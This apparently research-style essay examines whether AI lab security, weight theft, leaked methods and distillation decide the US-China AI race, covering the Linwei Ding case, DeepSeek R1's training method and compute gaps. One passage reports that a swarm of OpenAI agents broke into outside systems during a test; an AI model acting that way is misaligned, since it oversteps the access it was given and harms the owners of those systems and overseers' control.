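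Nuclear deterrence works partly because missile launches are easy to detect, whereas progress in AI is much harder to see. Satellite images can show how many buildings a lab has, but not whether it has just found a better training method, so a rival might strike too late or attack over a false alarm. Quiet sabotage doesn't deter a company that blames the failed training run on its own engineers. It is also hard to build defences that stop terrorists but let foreign intelligence agencies through. A state that stole the weights would hold another copy, which terrorists could then steal.

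### Securing the labs without racing

Aschenbrenner presented lab security and the race as parts of one programme, but several people who support tighter security oppose the race. One of the earliest was Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In a response published within days of the essays, he agreed that superintelligence might be close and that the labs should make security a top priority. But he thought nobody knew how to control a superintelligence and that the first country to build one would probably destroy itself along with everyone else. He wanted the United States to lead an international effort to stop superintelligence from being developed.

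Bensinger's reasons for security don't depend on America winning the race. If a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, every stolen copy adds another chance of disaster. Security also makes it easier to stop development, because if a lab halts its work but leaves its weights and methods exposed, whoever steals them can continue it.

The trust game can show how much this might matter. If holding back while China races were worth −10 to the United States, partly because China could start from stolen American models, the threshold for holding back would be 58%. If good security raised that payoff to −2, the threshold would fall to 27%, because a country that can protect what it already has risks less by waiting.

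Beijing may see the same measures differently, because guards, vetting and isolated data centres look much the same from outside whether a lab is preparing to stop development or to win the race. China could learn more about US intentions from what the United States does with its chips and best models than from its lab security. Some critics therefore want officials to be more specific about what they are protecting. Protecting certain model weights from theft is an ordinary security task that doesn't require treating every advance in AI as a move in a contest with China.

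Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI progress without stopping it. Two developments had alarmed him: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems during a test. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risks. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

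He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was even firmer about preserving that lead. It rejected a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supported working with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

None of Amodei's three steps is devoted to preventing theft, and neither is any of the five principles he proposed for legislation, which deal with risk assessments, testing, evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the general pace of development. Yet his plan needs secure labs at least as much as Aschenbrenner's does. If American companies slow down while China copies their work, their lead shrinks every month. Embedded evaluators would also give more people access to the labs' secrets, although a small and carefully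 vetted group need not add much risk.

Anthropic has made the connection with China elsewhere. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company asked for tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies mainly have to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company therefore wants to slow the most advanced work and protect its results, but it also wants China to stay behind. Its position separates security from racing less fully than Bensinger proposed.

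Critics of the plan raised opposing objections. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought a slowdown would give Beijing an advantage, while Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not stop while China continued, but asked which abilities a lead covered, how large it had to be and how long it would last. He also asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted. *The Manhattan Trap* centres on the same question.

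Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing agreement that keeps it in second place for good, so the United States will have to use threats to get a deal that binds both sides. If he is right, the hardest part of Amodei's plan is asking China to cooperate while promising American voters that China will never catch up. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits with China once America has clearly won has the same problem in a more extreme form.

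### How China has responded

Chinese commentators responded angrily to American statements about keeping a lead in AI. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, drew on the Chinese newspaper Global Times for *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), which attacked Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". So even a call to slow down looked hostile in Beijing when it came with a promise to keep America ahead. But such criticism is easy to make, and it doesn't show that China changed its plans.

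The two governments were also talking to each other. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Amodei later praised the White House for agreeing to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a modest step and limits nobody's research, but it shows that Beijing and Washington could agree on something after two years of American talk about winning, which is more than the most pessimistic reading of Sears would suggest.

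In late 2026, two years after the Commission's proposal, most analysts of Chinese policy still thought the government had other priorities. This suggests that American race talk did not quickly drive China into a race, though the effect may be slow or hidden. Chinese companies did talk more openly about self-improving AI, but they may have been influenced by American models as well as American speeches. So far, there is much better evidence that race talk has changed American policy than that it has changed China's.

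The most concrete Chinese measure came on 16 October 2026, when Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

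The timing suggests a reaction to Washington, which had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June and accused Chinese companies of distillation in September. But China had used this kind of tool before, in 2020, when it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok. That was also a reaction to American pressure, in a commercial dispute unrelated to superintelligence.

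The draft looks more like industrial policy than preparation for a race to AGI. Export controls add no chips, electricity or money to a Chinese project. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, so Chinese companies could keep publishing their models' weights. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the next war would be unlikely to make such releases easier.

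The draft also fits poorly with the idea that China has to steal to make progress in AI. Officials restrict exports of technology that they think foreigners want, so by October 2026 Beijing evidently believed that Chinese companies had AI methods of their own worth protecting.

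## What Chinese developers have obtained, and by which routes

Some of the methods that Beijing now wants to protect may have started out in American labs. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers have since acquired at least one method of the kind he had in mind. That alone doesn't prove him right, because they could have learned it without a theft. They can get what American labs know in four ways, and the public evidence for each is very different:

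| Route | Proved | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No Chinese theft from a leading American lab | Lab insiders told Gladstone that foreign states regularly stole weights | Whether an intelligence service has a copy |
| Theft of methods and designs by insiders or hackers | An engineer took data centre secrets from Google, and a hacker read OpenAI's staff forum | Chinese spies have got into every leading lab | Who the OpenAI hacker was, and whether a Chinese lab used any stolen secret |
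| Papers and hiring | Chinese labs build on methods that American labs published | Little, since most of this is legal | How much unpublished knowledge people take to new jobs |
| Distillation | The technique works, and labs in both countries use it | Six Chinese companies distilled American models on a huge scale | How much better it made their models |

### Stolen weights and the meaning of silence

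As of December 2026, neither the labs nor the US government appears to have publicly confirmed a Chinese theft of a leading model's weights. RAND counted two leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, and in both cases someone posted the files online for anyone to download.

The more likely a theft would be to become public, the stronger this silence is as evidence against one. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a theft has occurred at 50%. The silence should lower that estimate to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9) if a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, and to 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6) if it had an 80% chance.

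Past cases suggest that the chance of a theft being discovered and made public is fairly low. Google took more than a year and a half to discover that one of its own engineers was copying its secrets. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, who learned of it from a newspaper over a year later. A state agency would probably hide its work better than either thief did. Situational Awareness claims that states find dozens of unknown software flaws a year, and that defenders take seven years on average to detect them.

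Early models were also less worth stealing. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in June 2024 that it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful if someone else owned the company's latest technology, according to the New York Times report in The Star. Aschenbrenner thought much the same about GPT-4's weights. An absence of thefts in those years is therefore weak evidence that a more valuable model would be safe.

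The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence than the silence about theft. A company with a stolen copy of an American model's weights could run the model on its own machines as often as it liked, without paying for access or risking the closure of its accounts. Yet US agencies accuse leading Chinese developers of sending millions of requests to American services. If the accusation is true, those companies probably didn't have the weights. An intelligence service could still have a copy that it doesn't share with them.

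### The engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any lab, and he called Ding's arrest "probably just the tip of the iceberg". The courts have since confirmed that Ding stole from Google, but not that he did it for the Chinese government.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped AI chips run efficiently in its data centres, so he had permission to see much of what he took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted text into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

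Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in China, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded another company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In one document, Zhisuan mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

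Google became suspicious only when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as if he was at work. On about 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his earlier network activity and found the first uploads, which had begun more than 19 months earlier. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

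Google already had guards, badge-controlled floors, two-factor logins and a system that recorded some data transfers. It also limited network access for employees travelling to China. Prosecutors had reason to stress these measures, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But if their description is accurate, Google had records of what Ding was doing and didn't recognise it as theft.

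Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. The indictment alleged more than 1,000 files. Prosecutors later cited 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* counts more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, probably a subset.

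The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the systems that link thousands of these chips into a supercomputer, the software that assigns work to the chips, and a specialised network card. They would help someone build a data centre for training large models. They did not include model weights, and prosecutors did not describe them as methods for designing a model.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

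A theft is economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the files between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from the last months of 2023, when he cited national AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. They argued that he could have had the plan from the start, and that he downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria thought they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

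His ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials. At most, Ding wanted by late 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government". The judge also thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

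On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities that it tied to the theft, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

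It is unclear whether China gained anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer has an interest in saying this, but the judge's findings about the Chinese government also support it. The 19 months that Ding went unnoticed matter most for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a trained spy might do much better than a disorganised amateur.

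### The hacker at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and stole forum posts containing details about the design of the company's technology. These details were closer to the kind of secret Aschenbrenner worried about, but nobody has publicly shown a link to China.

The account comes from two people who spoke to the New York Times anonymously. They said executives kept the intrusion from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI either, so officials couldn't test at the time the executives' belief that no foreign government was involved. The contents of the posts are still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much work they would have saved a rival.

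### Published work and new employees

American labs published many of their most valuable early methods. The transformer came from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, and in 2022 Google DeepMind published its findings on how to balance model size against training data. The leading labs later became much more secretive, but Meta still shared designs freely in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models.

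Researchers also take what they know to new jobs. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI, and his change of employer was ordinary and lawful. Employees may legally take general skills to a new employer but not trade secrets, and the two are hard to tell apart when the knowledge is in someone's head. OpenAI can't legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and its head of security, Matt Knight, said in 2024 that the company needed the best minds even though hiring them "comes with some risks".

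Hiring from American labs seems to explain little of the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that alarmed Washington most. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

### Reasoning models as a test of the prediction

Aschenbrenner expected the methods for getting models past the data wall to come from reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data, though he did not specify which breakthroughs would leak. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success.

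OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model trained this way, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of reasoning in which it can try different approaches and correct mistakes. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. It kept the details of the training secret and hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

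DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained the method.

The researchers started with V3, a general language model that DeepSeek had released in December, and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. A program gave each answer a reward, and training made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average. In simplified form, the training signal for an answer is:

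- (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This procedure raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without worked examples of reasoning, from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition. For R1 itself, the researchers started with several thousand worked examples and added further rounds of training.

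A little over seven months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, and well before his window opened, China therefore had a key method of the kind he had predicted. But DeepSeek could have got it in at least three ways.

Theft is possible, since the central idea fits in a paragraph and someone could have passed it on at the kind of San Francisco party Aschenbrenner describes. News reports in November 2023 had also mentioned Q*, a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. But there is no public evidence of a spy, and DeepSeek's paper gives some reason to doubt that the company had OpenAI's full recipe. DeepSeek's researchers also tried grading every step of the model's reasoning and searching through possible next steps, as AlphaGo does, but neither worked well. They would have had less reason to try these methods if they had known what OpenAI did. However, the paper is DeepSeek's own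 account, and a company that had used stolen information would leave that out.

Independent work fits the evidence better. Seven months before o1 appeared, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) described DeepSeek's way of comparing answers within a group. OpenAI then announced that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which may have been the most useful information a rival could get. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model with a similar method on the same day as R1. Both companies might have learned from the same leak, but labs often reach an idea at about the same time once the groundwork is public, as Patel had argued to Aschenbrenner. The method also proved easy to repeat. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for less than $30 of computing power.

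Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek denied doing this deliberately but acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

A year later, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they wrote that DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small model that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available when R1 came out. The others, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, could have contributed only to the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later. Three of them, GPT-5,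 Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave.

The agencies did not list o1. DeepSeek may well have used answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o to improve its models' general abilities, but neither reasoned the way o1 did, so copying them can't explain the new skill. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult while OpenAI was hiding it.

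On this evidence, DeepSeek most likely developed R1's method itself, with o1 as proof that the approach was worth pursuing. Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the next important method, but probably wrong that it would need an American leak to get it. R1 is only one case, though, and the labs have kept many later methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which of those methods, if any, had reached China by his deadline of June 2026.

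### The distillation campaigns

Most accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 concerned distillation. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had widely distilled their models. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

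The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development.

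Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions that labs use to train a model from scratch. Ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the text Meta used for Llama 3. But a small amount of well-chosen material can greatly change a model near the end of its training. In an experiment described in DeepSeek's R1 paper, researchers trained a medium-sized model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and it scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, the set would total 4 billion tokens, about the scale the agencies describe.

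Distillation can therefore save a great deal of work, but it requires a good model to begin with. DeepSeek's researchers thought that developers would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning of their own to go beyond the best existing models.

The agencies' lists also mix several kinds of activity. Moonshot's list includes Claude Fable 5, which it allegedly used heavily to train Kimi K3, but also gpt-oss-20b, one of the models that OpenAI published for anyone to download. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write some of its own software, which isn't distillation, though American companies may object to it. The lists don't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from the answers of American models.

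The agencies made a better point about costs when they called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of distilled data. DeepSeek had already warned in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, so it would understate the full cost of developing the model even if no distilled data had been used.

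China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had distilled Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but offered to discuss AI in government talks. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

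In Xinhua's account, the commerce ministry didn't specifically deny that the six companies had distilled American models, but mainly objected to the claim that this was wrong. The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the dispute is largely about permission. Chinese developers that publish their weights invite others to build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Violating those terms is different from breaking into a lab, although the American companies may lose some of the same advantage.

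It is still unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Distillation probably isn't the only cause, because the New York Times was already describing Chinese systems as nearly as powerful as the leading American ones in July 2024, before the campaigns in the advisory began. The question is still open for models as recent as Kimi K3. Settling it would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies know exactly which answers they used.

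### Which routes a lock-down would have closed

Aschenbrenner's lock-down would probably have stopped Ding if it had covered him. Employees who work in isolated rooms can't upload files to a personal account, and close monitoring might have revealed his outside jobs. RAND expects even a lab at SL3, the middle of its scale, to stop insiders. But Aschenbrenner suggested concentrating on the few dozen researchers who know the details of each breakthrough. Ding worked on data centre software, so a lab that watched only its leading researchers would have missed him. At OpenAI, strict compartments would have limited how much a hacker could read in one forum.

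A lock-down would have done much less to prevent R1. OpenAI had already kept o1's recipe secret, and DeepSeek needed only the published research and the knowledge that OpenAI had succeeded. To withhold that knowledge, OpenAI would have had to keep o1 off the market. A lock-down also could not have withdrawn papers published in earlier years. Aschenbrenner's list of measures does include "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" for research staff, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to hire them.

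Moving every lab's weights to a military base would not have stopped distillation, because distillers use the same service as paying customers. The advisory therefore recommended that companies detect suspicious use, alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information with one another, none of which requires guards or security clearances.

So far, locking down the labs would have closed the routes with the least public evidence of having helped China, and left open the ones that probably helped it most. That could change if labs kept their most powerful models for their own use. Rivals might not know that such a model existed, and they could not distil it without customer access. They would have to steal it or build their own, which is the situation Aschenbrenner feared most when he imagined the theft of an automated researcher.

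## Whether stolen models or methods would decide the outcome

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that any American lead "would vanish" if China stole an automated researcher at the right moment. That may be true on the day of the theft, but whether the theft decides the race depends on what both sides do in the following months and on what China would have had anyway. His argument requires that the theft let China catch up or win when it would otherwise have lost. A theft that saves China half a year of work but leaves the United States ahead helps China without deciding the race.

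### The gap that a thief could close

The immediate gain from stealing a model is its lead over the thief's own best model. Most public measurements put the American lead over China at several months. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

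The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results from its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Other reports describe near equality. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. But a small difference in scores can hide a long delay if the tests are easy. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters:

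| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models answer almost everything on the mathematics test correctly, so it can't distinguish between them. The gap is much wider in programming and hacking, which are closer to what an automated researcher or an intelligence agency would need.

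The same problem makes it hard to say whether the gap grew in 2026. When Kimi K3 caught up with the leading models in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that newer American models could restore some distance. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months.

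In December the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) pointed out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with 47. It had ranked fourth until the firm introduced harder tests in October. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had missed, which would mean China was further behind in the summer than it appeared.

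Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to put the leading American labs 10 to 100 times or more ahead of open models in effective compute. But in the first months of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. At the rate of progress in methods he assumed, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute, and a seven-month lead to having about twice as much.

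He did make an exception for secrets that leaked instantly, so a small gap alone doesn't refute him. Chinese spying could have kept the gap small, but so could published research, independent discovery and distillation. These measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a lab could be further ahead with a model it keeps to itself.

Several forum users have published retrospectives on the essay's forecasts. One from June 2025 found that computing power and efficiency were growing at roughly the predicted pace, while AI revenue was several months behind. Of two more published in 2026, one found revenue well short of the forecast, and the other judged the prediction about open models wrong. AI did much of the work on both, so their grades are mainly useful for finding evidence. Epoch AI's figures support the verdict on open models for the first half of 2026, but the verdict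 is less certain on the harder tests introduced in October.

### Chips, electricity, people and adoption

Spying is one of many ways Chinese developers can improve their models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China produces itself (computing power, talent and data) from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes espionage, smuggled chips, distillation and the use of American models to do research.

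The American advantage is largest in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

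On the public evidence, China has gained far more from smuggled chips than from stolen weights. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's stock of AI chips, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents.

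A single American site can now hold more than half that much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million. Chinese developers also lose time to the software that runs Chinese chips, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs.

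Electricity is China's best chance of offsetting this disadvantage, but China needs many more chips before it can use its advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner thought China could build a 100-gigawatt cluster much more easily than the United States could. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100. At that ratio, a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 48 million H100 equivalents, 24 times China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

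That could change after 2030. In the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a defender of one American forecast gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after that date. By then China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips, and American companies might be running short of electricity.

Chinese researchers have done well with the chips they have. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, credits their efficiency for part of the progress that US agencies blame on distillation. Caixin reports that China leads in AI publications, with 41% of the top papers. The strength of its own research reduces China's need to steal ideas.

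The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that inventions such as electricity change the balance of power as they spread through an economy. This takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their industries. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more economically because its factories widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

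If AI follows this pattern, stealing a model will decide very little, because hospitals and factories will still have to learn how to use it. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* adds that high wages give American companies a strong reason to automate. But Beijing has made adoption a priority, and cheap, freely available models may help.

Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, because a country could gain a decisive military advantage before most of its companies had learned to use the technology.

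### What a stolen model is worth without the chips

A stolen model soon becomes outdated. Since September 2024, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, a stolen copy would fall eight points behind, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, in about seven months. If the thief's own developers had been seven months behind, they would by then have built an equally good model themselves. The thief gains a lasting advantage only by using the stolen model to make something better, or by stealing again.

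Making something better takes computing power. As an illustration, suppose a thief gets an automated researcher and all of the leader's methods, so the two start level, but the thief has only a tenth of the leader's compute. If the speed of research rises in proportion to compute, the thief works a tenth as fast. If speed rises with the square root of compute, the thief works about a third as fast (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The table shows how far behind the thief would be a year later, measured by how long ago the leader had reached the same point:

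| Thief's share of the leader's compute | Behind after a year, if speed is proportional to compute | Behind after a year, if speed follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10.8 months | 8.2 months |
| One quarter | 9 months | 6 months |
| One half | 6 months | 3.5 months |

During rapid progress, these delays would leave a thief far behind. If the leader made Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold gain in a year, a thief working a tenth as fast would manage only about a threefold improvement in that time, and one working a third as fast about 38-fold. The thief might still be much better off than before the theft, and would eventually catch up if the leader reached a limit that further research couldn't overcome.

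The same calculation bears on Aschenbrenner's fear that a theft would leave no time for safety work. Suppose the leader works for six months after the theft and then pauses. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would need another 13 months to catch up under the square-root rule, and 54 months under the proportional rule. A thief with half the compute would need about two and a half months under the first rule and six under the second. After the same theft, the leader could therefore pause for a long time and stay ahead if the thief had a tenth of its compute, but not if the thief had half.

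A tenth of the leader's compute is a realistic starting point for a Chinese company, but a national project might have much more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's AI compute when the leading American company had 10–15%. If Beijing gathered most of the country's chips into one project, that project might have 10% of the world's compute, while its American rival had 15–20%. The thief would then have at least half as much compute as the leader, rather than a tenth or less.

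It is unclear which rule is closer to the truth. Chinese labs have had far less compute for years without falling steadily further behind, which seems to count against strict proportionality. But in those years they could read American papers, learn from American products and distil American models. They would get much less of that help if the leader's automated researchers were making progress in secret.

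### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed published story of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as fiction that describes month by month how AI might develop. The team ran about 25 simulation exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. The two leading companies in the story, both invented, are OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

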